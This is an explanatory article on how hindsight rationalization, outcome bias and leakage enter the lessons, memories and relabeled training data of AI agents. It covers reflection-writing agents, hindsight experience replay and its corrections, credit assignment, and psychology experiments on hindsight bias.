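# Hindsight Rationalization in the Data That AI Agents Learn From

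## How an explanation written afterwards becomes something an agent learns from

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by running commands or calling outside tools, reading the output, and choosing the next step. Many agents also learn from their own attempts. After an attempt ends, a model writes a short text about what happened and what to do next time, and later attempts draw on that text. Because the model writes the text after the result is available, it can make an error called hindsight rationalization, in which it builds an explanation backward from the result and presents it as the reasoning that led to that result.

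People make the same error, and psychologists have measured related ones since the 1970s. When an agent makes it, the explanation is also data, and the agent's next decision or the next version of the model depends on it.

### From act to lesson

Suppose an agent exports a shop's sales records every night, using either of two tools that cost the same. In the log of past runs, tool A succeeded in 170 of 200 and tool B in 120 of 200. One night the agent reads the log, picks A for its better record, and receives the error "temporarily unavailable". The agent stops there, so the export fails.

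A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, defines it more narrowly, as a list of observations paired with actions. The pre-outcome record contains what the agent observed, believed and decided before the result. Anything written once the result is known belongs to the post-outcome record. This always includes a reflection, or lesson, which is a text about a finished attempt that is meant to guide later ones.

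ReasoningBank, a memory system whose developers released their code, instructs a model to write such an explanation after a failed attempt. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reprints this instruction with small changes. The model receives the task and the trajectory and is told that the agent failed. It "must first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then write at most three memory items, each with a title, a sentence on when to use it, and one to three sentences of advice. Successful attempts get a separate instruction. A model following the failure instruction has to give a reason, even though the trajectory of a night like this one may not contain any.

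The agent stores the reflection as its own entry, separate from the trajectory it was based on. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage because the entry leaves out the noise of the run. But the entry can also leave out the information a reader would need to check it.

One route from there to a later decision is agent memory. The text stays outside the model, and the agent's software places it in the prompt on later tasks; the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, do not change. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known early example. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the arrangement as a loop:

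aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π chooses an action a from the current input x, its goals g, and whatever the reading function R retrieves from the memory M. The update U then makes a new memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o and any reward r. The output of each equation is therefore an input to the other. If the memory contains the line "use B first", the agent calls B, and the log gains no further runs of A that could correct the line. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a software interface always returns errors with a certain parameter. It then avoids that call permanently, so it never sees evidence that it was wrong. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, agents save such lessons to lasting storage based on their own judgment, with no separate step to check whether the lessons are true.

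The other route is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) have an agent attempt a programming task, see the available feedback and write an explanation of its own attempt. They then train the same model only on the words of that explanation.

In machine learning a label is the output that training pushes a model to produce for a given input, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Here the label is a sentence. Strictly it is a series of small labels, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the quantity that training reduces is

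loss = −(1/T) Σ log π(yⱼ | h, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where h is the context (the task, the attempt and the feedback), yⱼ is the j-th token of an explanation, and T is the total number of explanation tokens. Training lowers the loss by making the sentence more probable in that context. One can check "cat" against the photograph. A sentence like "the export failed because the file was too large for A, so use B" packs an event, a cause and a recommendation into one label, and the loss contains no term for whether any of them is right. Light and colleagues applied no separate filter for quality either. Even so, the small model they trained went from solving 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, to 49.2%. Later attempts saw none of the stored explanations, so the gain must have come through the weights. The paper ends with a warning that such training could also "reinforce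 plausible but mistaken explanations".

In a related practice, one model sees a question with its correct answer and writes reasoning that connects them, and another model trains on that reasoning. The difficulty, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that the first model draws its text from P(reasoning | question, answer), while the trained model has to work from P(reasoning | question) because new questions will come without answers.

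The routes also differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. An engineer can open a memory store, find the line about tool B and delete it. But as Du points out, a belief stored in a model's weights is hard to locate, and methods for removing it are immature.

### Four faults in one note

Suppose that the export agent writes this the next morning:

> The records had to go out, and A was unavailable. Choosing A was a bad decision. A was likely to fail from the start. The export failed because the file was too large for A.

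All four sentences are faulty, each in its own way.

"Choosing A was a bad decision" is an example of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time. Given that information, A was by far the better tool. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolate this bias by giving a judge everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including probabilities, and then adding the outcome. If the judge's rating of the decision still depends on the outcome, the judge is biased.

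The statement "It was likely from the start that A would fail" shows hindsight bias, the belief, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The chance of failure recorded in the log was about 15%. Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in people in 1975. It is easy to confuse with outcome bias because the two often occur together, but Baron and Hershey distinguish them. In hindsight bias, the outcome changes the judged probability, which then affects the verdict on the decision. In outcome bias, the outcome affects the verdict directly, so a writer can accept the 15% figure and still call the choice bad because it failed. A writer with hindsight bias might instead raise the figure to 60% and then reason correctly from the wrong number.

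The file size is an invented cause. It appears nowhere in the trajectory, where the only clue is an error message about availability. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, attribute such inventions to sparse feedback. A trajectory may contain dozens of actions but has only one label, success or failure, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which action mattered. In one of their cases, from a simulated household, a stored rule stated that a task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp. The run from which the rule was drawn contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without any memory. *Honest Lying* (2026) identifies the same weakness in Reflexion, which assumes that the model's diagnosis of a failure is causally correct.

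Wrong lessons seem to explain only some of the failures that occur when an agent uses memory. Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge linked 184 of them (52%) to a memory item the agent had followed, including 70 (20% of all failures) in which the item itself was wrong. In most of the other linked cases, the agent had applied a sound item beyond its scope or misused it. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures, some of which are probably ordinary variation between runs.

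The remaining statement, "A was unavailable", is true but in the wrong place. The agent learned of the problem only from the error message, yet the note includes it in the description of the situation the agent faced when it chose. This is hindsight leakage, in which information that existed only after the outcome appears in text that readers take to describe the time before. Anyone who learns from the note will picture an agent that called a tool it knew to be down. Medical test cases can have the same problem because their writers often rework them from discharge summaries. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared such summaries with a reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded when patients arrived. Four language models diagnosed 25.4% of cases correctly from the arrival records and 39.7% from the summaries. Leakage accounts for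 at most this difference, because the arrival records also lack the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside.

These faults need different checks. A fact-checker would pass the leaked sentence, and only comparing dates exposes it. Dates don't help with the invented cause, which has to be checked by reading the trajectory or running the agent again with a smaller file. Detecting hindsight bias requires a probability that someone recorded beforehand. The natural check for outcome bias is to show a judge the same decision with the opposite result.

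### How far one failure should move the estimate

In the two-tool example, a uniform prior treats every possible reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first run. With that prior, the expected reliability after s successes in n runs is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is 171/202, or about 0.847, for A and 121/202, or about 0.599, for B. One more failure lowers A's estimate to 171/203, or about 0.842, so the bad night reduces A's lead of nearly 25 percentage points by less than half a point. If A's true reliability never changes, its estimate would fall below B's only after 84 failures in a row.

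Suppose the model then writes, "The export failed because A is unreliable. Use B first from now on." The trajectory supports only "The export failed." "Because" adds a cause, though the run showed only a symptom. "Is unreliable" turns one event into a lasting trait, though in the log A fails about once in seven runs and B twice in five. Nothing in the run supports the advice about B, since the agent never called B that night. "From now on" leaves the agent no occasion to check the advice again. An agent that followed it would lose about 24 more exports in every hundred nights.

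Models do write lessons of this kind, but they also write good ones. Nakayashiki built 256 small worlds on the same plan and had 11 models write lessons after a chance failure, meaning a bad result from a sound decision. In a world where the better tool had worked in 210 of 240 runs and the other in 145, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. But in another world, where the tools had worked in 155 and 119 of 180 runs and the log entries described failures as independent one-off events, Grok 4.7 concluded that "historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check". The opposite of a chance failure is a lucky success, a good result from an unsound decision. For example, the agent calls B without checking the log, B happens to work, and the lesson recommends B.

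This reasoning assumes that A still works as it did before. If the company behind A has shut the service down, "use B first" is the right lesson, and an agent that put the failure down to bad luck would fail every night. Suppose a tool like A breaks permanently about once in 200 runs and fails every time after that. One failure raises the probability of a permanent break from 0.5% to about 3%, and A remains the better choice. After a third failure in a row, the probability is about 60%, and the agent should switch. If an outage notice had already raised the probability to about 6%, the agent should switch after a single failure. The right lesson also depends on whether the error message reads "temporarily unavailable" or "this service has closed".

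An outcome is informative when it can change an estimate that the next decision depends on. In Baron and Hershey's playing-card example, a person learns from each draw if they don't know how many cards in the deck are red, but not if they know the deck is ordinary and return the card each time. Similarly, an agent learns little from one more run of Tool A after 200 runs in stable conditions. For a new tool with no record, a single failure cuts the expected reliability from 0.5 to 0.33 under the same uniform prior. Often the record doesn't settle which situation the agent is in. Half of Nakayashiki's worlds include no statement that failures are independent, and in those Nakayashiki treats a switch to the worse tool as a departure from the log but does not call it a clear error.

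Even when A really has broken, choosing it was still a good decision given what the agent knew at the time. A reflection can be correct to recommend B next time, but it is wrong if its reason is that choosing A was a bad decision.

Hiding results from whoever writes the lessons would not help either, because learning from experience depends on knowing the result. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, lessons written by a model that could see the success or failure label raised an agent's average score over eight sets of tasks from 79.5 to 87.0. But the evidence may support only part of a text written after the outcome, so it is important to identify that part. For the export agent, the evidence shows only that A failed once, with this message, and that its record is now 170 of 201. It might be worth adding a suggestion to try B, as long as it applies only when A returns an error.

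No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Hindsight relabeling changes the goal attached to a past attempt so that whatever the agent achieved counts as what it intended, and mathematical analysis can show exactly when this distorts what a learner concludes from chance results. Experimenters can isolate the bias in people by holding a decision fixed and varying only its result. They can do the same with language models, and can also have a model write a lesson from an assigned result and test whether a second session follows it. Studies of agents that accumulate memories are less controlled, but they show what builds up over many tasks. Fine-tuning experiments measure whether training on explanations makes a model better or worse, but a change in score seldom reveals which sentences caused it. Audits of medical records, forecasting data and the logs of deployed agents can establish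 how often later knowledge appears in text supposedly written earlier, but not what anyone would have decided without that knowledge.

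## What the mathematics of hindsight relabeling shows

Programs learned from relabeled failures before language models wrote reflections, and the older practice is simple enough to analyze exactly. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Each step receives a numerical score called a reward, and the program's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. Many tasks have sparse rewards, meaning every attempt gets the same score until the first success, so the program may learn nothing from thousands of failures.

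### Replaying a failure with another goal

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate the waste with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed. Yet the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their method, known as HER, turns that observation into training data:

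1. The program receives a goal, for example to push a box to the left edge of a table, and makes an attempt. It stores each step of the trajectory together with the goal and the reward.
2. It picks a goal that the attempt did achieve. In the simplest version this is wherever the box ended up, say the middle of the table.
3. It computes the reward of every step again, as if the middle had been the goal from the start. A step that leaves the box there now scores 0 instead of −1.
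4. It stores the relabeled copy beside the original and trains on random samples of both.

Step 2 needs a function that takes any state of the world and returns a goal satisfied by that state. Step 3 needs a reward function that works for any goal. Both are trivial for a box on a table, because the goal is a position and the reward depends only on the distance to it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) makes two further assumptions explicit: a goal is either met or not met, and each state achieves exactly one goal. The learning algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

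The swap is legitimate because a goal affects which actions the program chooses but not what those actions do. A push that moves the box ten centimeters would have moved it ten centimeters whatever the goal. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result, if the program can also reach every goal from every starting point. Unbiased means that HER's updates point, on average, toward the correct values.

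The gain from HER can be large. In one of Andrychowicz and colleagues' tests, a program has to match a random target pattern by flipping one bit per step in a row of bits. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a program that starts with random flips will almost never reach the target. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits, and adding HER raised the limit to 50. In another set of tests, a simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box into the air. A standard algorithm learned none of these tasks, but with HER it learned all of them almost perfectly. HER helped even when the researchers cared about only one goal. The lifting policy then succeeded on a physical robot in two of five trials, and in five of five after retraining with noise in the position readings.

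### When chance decides what an attempt reaches

Suppose that an action leads to X with probability 0.2 and to Y with probability 0.8, whatever the goal. A program stores 1,000 samples of it. Half keep their original goal, drawn evenly from X and Y, and half carry the goal that the action happened to reach. On average, the samples labeled with goal X look like this:

| Samples labeled "goal X" | Number | Reached X |
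|---|---|---|
| Original goal kept | 250 | 50 |
| Relabeled afterwards | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 350 | 150 |

A program that estimates the chance of reaching X from these samples gets 150/350, or 43%, when the true chance is 20%. For Y it gets 600/650, or 92%, instead of 80%. The two estimates add up to 135%, although the action can reach only one of the two places. Both are too high because relabeling adds only successes. When an attempt ends at Y, relabeling adds a success for Y but no failure for X. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias. If the action always led to Y, the samples labeled X would consist of 250 failures, and both estimates would be right.

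The distortion grows with the number of possible goals. Let p be the true chance of reaching X and q the share of original goals that name X. With half the samples relabeled, the estimate is

p(1 + q) / (p + q)

In the example, q is 0.5. If the original goals were spread evenly over a hundred places, q would be 0.01 and the estimate would be 96%.

This formula increases with p, so relabeling preserves the order of two gambles on the same goal. Relabeling does harm when a gamble competes with a dependable option. Suppose a slow route always reaches X, but the program discounts late successes and values this one at 0.35 of an immediate success. Relabeling leaves the slow route's value at 0.35 but raises the gamble's from 0.20 to 0.43, so the program chooses the gamble.

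Blier and Ollivier built an extreme case by adding to an environment a single action that throws the agent to a random place and freezes it there permanently. Wherever the agent lands, the relabeled sample records that place as its goal. They proved that HER overestimates this action in every state where it is available, and in their experiments HER learned to always take it. They also equate this error with hindsight bias in people. The results are similar, but the mechanisms may differ, because HER involves no judgment and the overestimate comes entirely from which samples are counted.

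That makes the error correctable. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, had published a list of open research problems around HER, which according to Blier and Ollivier included the need for an unbiased version. The method of Schramm and colleagues, USHER, gives each sample a weight that cancels the effect of relabeling:

weight = P(label X) / P(label X, given what the action reached)

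In the example, 35% of all samples carry the label X, compared with 75% of those that reached X and 25% of those that reached Y. The successes therefore get a weight of 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, and the failures get 0.35/0.25, or 1.4. With these weights, the 150 successes count as 70 and the 200 failures as 280, so successes make up 70/350, or 20%, of the weighted total.

In a real task nobody knows these shares, so USHER trains a network to predict which goals an agent will reach from each state. It also keeps two goals for every sample, the one that steered the agent's actions and the one used to compute the reward, and it mixes in randomly drawn goals so that the weights never require dividing by zero. In a simulation where a car had to pass a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light and USHER learned to wait. With a simulated robot that threw a ball in occasional wind, HER reached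 a 55% success rate and USHER 75%. On a physical robot with an unreliable shortcut, HER succeeded in four of ten trials and USHER in six. That is too few trials to mean much alone, but in simulation the same task gave success rates of about 50% for HER and nearly 100% for USHER. On tasks without randomness the two did equally well. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its proof assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

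According to Schramm and colleagues, the proof for an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, wrongly assumes that once the state and action are known, the goal carries no further information about the next state. The assumption holds when the goal is chosen before the action, but hindsight relabeling chooses the goal afterward, based on where the action led. Blier and Ollivier derived unbiased methods that don't use relabeled goals, but learning with them is noisier.

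### Copying what worked

HER estimates how good each action is. A simpler family of methods skips this estimate and trains a policy to copy the actions from attempts that reached some outcome. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), this family includes fine-tuning language models on their own reasoning whenever it ends in a correct answer.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what such a policy learns. Call the old policy β(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and let e be the outcome. A perfect imitator reproduces how often each action occurs among the attempts that reached e, and Bayes' rule gives that share:

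P(a | s, e) = β(a | s) × P(e | s, a) / P(e | s)

The denominator is the same for all actions, so the new policy's probability for each action is proportional to the old policy's probability times the chance of the outcome given that action. An action can therefore account for most of the successes merely because the agent took it often.

Suppose the old policy picks R 90% of the time and S 10%. R succeeds in 50% of attempts and S in 90%. A hundred attempts then yield, on average, 45 successes with R and 9 with S. A policy that imitates these successes picks R 83% of the time (45 of 54). Its success rate rises from 54% to about 57%, though always choosing S would give 90%.

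Repetition helps, because each round of collecting new attempts and copying the successes multiplies the odds of R against S by 5/9. The share of R falls to 74%, 61% and 46%, and after ten rounds it is below 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues show that with a single desired outcome and exact updates, this procedure ends at the best policy. The procedure cannot recover an action that the old policy never tried, because that action's probability starts at zero and stays there when multiplied by its chance of success.

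The guarantee no longer holds when there are several goals. The relabeled data for one goal then include actions that the agent took while pursuing another, so the method first averages the policies for all goals and then favors the actions that suit each one. In one small example from Eysenbach and colleagues, this averaging reduced the reward by 13%. In another, with three actions and three goals, repeated rounds left two of the three policies worse than at the start. Their remedy divides the learned policy by the average one, which cancels the averaging. It improved results by a median of only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but the median gain was 149% when they skewed the data toward certain actions and 62% when they skewed it toward certain goals. Copying successes seems to do little damage when the data are balanced, but a working agent's logs usually won't be, because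 the agent keeps repeating the same actions.

A related method, best known from the Decision Transformer, labels each action in an attempt with the attempt's total reward. A model learns to predict the action from the situation and that total, and a user then asks for a high total. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested it on a gambling game with three actions, which appear equally often in the training data. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble, so a model asked for 1 still gambles a third of the time. Its average result is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More training data would not correct this, because it would only bring the model's gambling rate closer to one third.

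Paster and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way can reach a requested goal consistently if and only if selecting the attempts that reached it leaves the behavior of the environment unchanged. Selecting the winning gambles violates this condition because gambling always wins in the selected data. Their method, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups that contain no information about how chance events turned out, then replaces each attempt's own result with its group's average. All attempts that took the gamble are now labeled −2.5, and a request for 1 produces the safe action. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where winning scores 1, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer's score. ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves before it can separate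 the effects of chance from those of the agent's actions, and Paster and colleagues expect it to fail where the environment is too hard to learn.

Most standard tests would not have exposed a method's failure to distinguish luck from skill, because the robot simulations and video games in common use are deterministic or nearly so. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a method can make the distinction.

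### How much credit one action deserves

Copying successes confuses how often the agent chose an action with how much the action helped. Dividing by the old policy separates the two. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define a hindsight distribution h, the probability that the agent had chosen an action given the outcome that followed, and compare it with the policy π:

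h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the outcome. In the example above, R accounts for 83% of the successes but 90% of the choices, so its ratio is 0.93 and it deserves less credit than average, even though it produced most of the successes. The ratio for S is 1.67.

Harutyunyan and colleagues use the same quantities to derive a credit for each result, (1 − π/h) times the reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success with R gets a credit of −0.08 and a success with S gets 0.4. Since R succeeds half the time and S nine times in ten, their average credits are −0.04 and 0.36. These averages equal their success rates, 50% and 90%, minus the overall rate of 54%. The formula subtracts an amount from the reward that depends on the final result, but they proved that this doesn't bias learning.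 They tested the method on small diagnostic tasks, including a choice between two actions with overlapping, noisy rewards, where it learned faster than a standard algorithm.

Later information can make a judgment fairer, as *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates. Many algorithms make an action more likely when its result beats a reference value, called a baseline. In the paper's example, Alice plays soccer badly with children she has just met, but her team wins because a teammate, Megan, is very good. Alice had no way to know this before the game, so a baseline set then gives her team a 50% chance of winning, and the win reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill gives the team a much higher chance of winning, so Alice's actions get little credit for the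 win.

The baseline may include information from the future if, given the situation, that information is statistically independent of the action. Megan's skill qualifies because nothing Alice did that day could change it. The final score doesn't qualify because it depends on what Alice did. A baseline that included the score would always equal the result, so the difference would always be zero and Alice would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues proved that when the condition holds, the estimate stays unbiased and the gap between result and baseline varies no more than it would without the future information. When the condition fails, a correction factor can remove the bias but may add noise.

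The guarantee concerns an average over many attempts, so it does not justify a lesson drawn from one attempt, even if the decision did not cause any of the later information the lesson uses. For the export agent with its two tools, a baseline that included the outage would score the choice of tool A below average on the night it failed, and only the many nights when A worked would offset that score.

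The difficulty for language agents is estimating h. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the original method trains a separate model over the set of possible actions, but an agent that acts by writing text has no short list of actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces HCAPO, which instead runs the language model a second time with the outcome in its prompt. *RELACE* (2026) similarly takes an action from a finished trajectory and computes the model's probability for that text twice, first with the original prompt and then with the final observation added. It bases credit on the change between the two scores.

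The equation above holds only if h is the true share of attempts. A language model given the ending in its prompt may instead estimate how well the action fits the ending as a story, which would be a numerical form of rationalization. A simple consistency check is to average h over all outcomes, weighted by their frequency, which must give the original policy. In the example, R makes up 83.3% of the successes and 97.8% of the failures, and 0.54 × 0.833 + 0.46 × 0.978 is 0.90, matching the original policy's probability of R. Probabilities from a prompted model may fail this check, and passing would not prove them correct, since a model that ignored the outcome would also pass.

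### Relabeling in words

When the goal is an instruction in ordinary language, relabeling means rewriting the instruction. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) presents Hindsight Instruction Relabeling as the first use of the idea for language models. The method alternates between having the model answer a set of instructions and training it on those answers, with each instruction changed to fit its answer. For example, a wrong answer to a sum becomes a correct response to a request for a wrong answer. This lets the model learn from its failures as well as its successes. The method did better than the comparison methods on tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language tests.

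*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) keeps the original instruction and turns the feedback into text. Each training example contains several answers to one prompt, each with a phrase that marks it as better or worse. A user later adds the phrase for a good answer to the prompt. This is a return-conditioned policy that uses words instead of a number, so the same formula applies. The probability that the model gives an answer is proportional to how often it wrote that answer before, multiplied by how often that answer was marked as good.

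*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses a narrower rule that is easier to defend. If an instruction asks for a summary in French, under 100 words and without names, and the answer meets the first two requirements but contains a name, the method deletes the third requirement and trains on the rest as a success. The remaining requirements come from the original instruction, so the same checker can check them again. Nothing random happens between writing the answer and checking it, so this case is close to the deterministic one where HER is sound.

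For agents that use websites and tools, *AgentHER* (2026) has one language model read a summary of what a failed attempt achieved and write a new user request that would make the attempt "a PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution". A second, independent model compares the request with the trajectory and rejects it unless the observations support every claim. The first model replaces HER's function from states to goals, and the second replaces the reward function. This check should catch invented achievements but not luck, because a trajectory in which a careless choice happened to work still supports the new request. The instructions to the two models also don't exclude details that the agent discovered only along the way. If an agent looking for a cheap kettle ends up on the page of a particular blue kettle, the new request can name that kettle. The training example would then contain hindsight leakage,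 because it would show an agent that knew from the start what to look for.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels the failures of robot models that follow written commands on tasks they cannot yet do, in the hope that practice on what the failures did accomplish will carry over to those tasks.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) describes another method, ECHO, in which a language model reads an attempt, proposes goals that the agent could have reached, and writes an improved trajectory or description for each. HER relabels things that happened, whereas ECHO stores plans that nobody has carried out and has no true reward function to test them against. The paper warns that a very short description, stored early, can make later ones ineffective.

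### Explanations have no reward to recompute

All these results depend on step 3 of HER, where a function computes the reward for the new goal. The relabeled sample is then true, because the box is in the middle of the table. There is no such function for a written explanation. "The export failed because the file was too large" is a claim about what would have happened with a smaller file. The trajectory doesn't include an attempt with a smaller file, so a program can't compute that outcome from the record.

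The available data show how much an explanation can depend on the label. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes an agent that builds a knowledge base from reflections on its attempts and also relabels some failures as successes at other tasks. The paper reports that "the same agent behavior receives opposite polarity" from the model that writes the reflections, which gives advice on what went wrong if the label is failing and on what to do if it is passing. Relabeling raised the share of passing attempts from half to about two thirds and improved success rates on every benchmark, so the extra text was useful. Both pieces of advice may even be correct, since an action can be wrong for one task and right for another. But the formulas for correcting a biased frequency do not apply to advice, which isn't a frequency. The BREW agent also runs the relabeled task again, and the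 new run need not repeat the old one, so chance events can turn out differently.

Engineers can measure the effect of a decision directly if they can restore the state before it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) returns a language agent to a saved point before a decision, runs it once with the original action and once with an alternative, and compares the results. Replaying every decision would take a lot of computation, so a model predicts the effect of each action, and a few randomly chosen replays correct the predictions. If a replay had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, its prediction error is multiplied by ten, which removes systematic error on average even when the predictor is poor. The method estimates numerically how one action's effect differs from another's, so to test a sentence about file size this way, somebody would first have to translate it into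 a change that the replay can make.

Even a perfect measure of an action's effect would not show whether the agent could have foreseen it. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that common training methods for language agents compute their updates only from information that became available after the action. If two agents take the same step and it fails in the same way, they get the same update, even if one expected the failure and the other had good reason to expect success. The training data would need to include what each agent believed when it acted to distinguish the two cases.

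## How people judge and remember decisions once they know the result

To measure hindsight bias and outcome bias in people, psychologists often keep a case the same and change only its result.

### One passage, four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One described a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence giving one of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff assigned these outcomes at random, so most of those students read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

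| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened. The right-hand column adds up to 171%, although only one of the four endings can be true. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, two of them cases from psychotherapy. For all 24 outcomes, people gave a higher probability if they had been told the outcome happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

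The ending students read also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11.

Some of this effect could be learning. Fischhoff concedes that someone who hears of one more Gurka victory may have good reason to think such victories more common. Two further experiments therefore told students the outcome and asked them to answer as someone who didn't know it would. In one, students answered as if they had never read the outcome, but still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who really hadn't. In the other, they guessed the answers of uninformed students, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original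 10.8. Students who knew the outcome also gave more reasons for their guesses than those who did not, so a long list of reasons in a lesson is poor evidence that the outcome was predictable.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did occur, but they remembered calling almost none of those events very unlikely, so they had little reason to change how they made predictions.

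### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. Here, d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who does not.

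In *The hindsight bias* (1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which they considered small. They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision under some conditions and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people under others, depending on the type of outcome information and the familiarity of the task. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. An agent's review of its own attempt is closer to a case history, for which Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects.

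Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students had to ignore the ending, have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found the bias. The average d was 0.60, according to the FORRT replication database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and d was only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. They had preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting data. The FORRT entry lists another failed replication, from 2024, but its result is worded almost exactly like the Brazilian one, so both may describe the same experiment. The bias is well established across many procedures, but this one does not produce it reliably.

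### Sound decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by asking students to rate decisions with known odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate, and the man recovers in one version and dies in another. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of comparisons and higher after a failure in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier rating.

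Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the case described, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, forty participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the gamble he turned down would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

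Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no, yet their ratings showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successful decisions higher.

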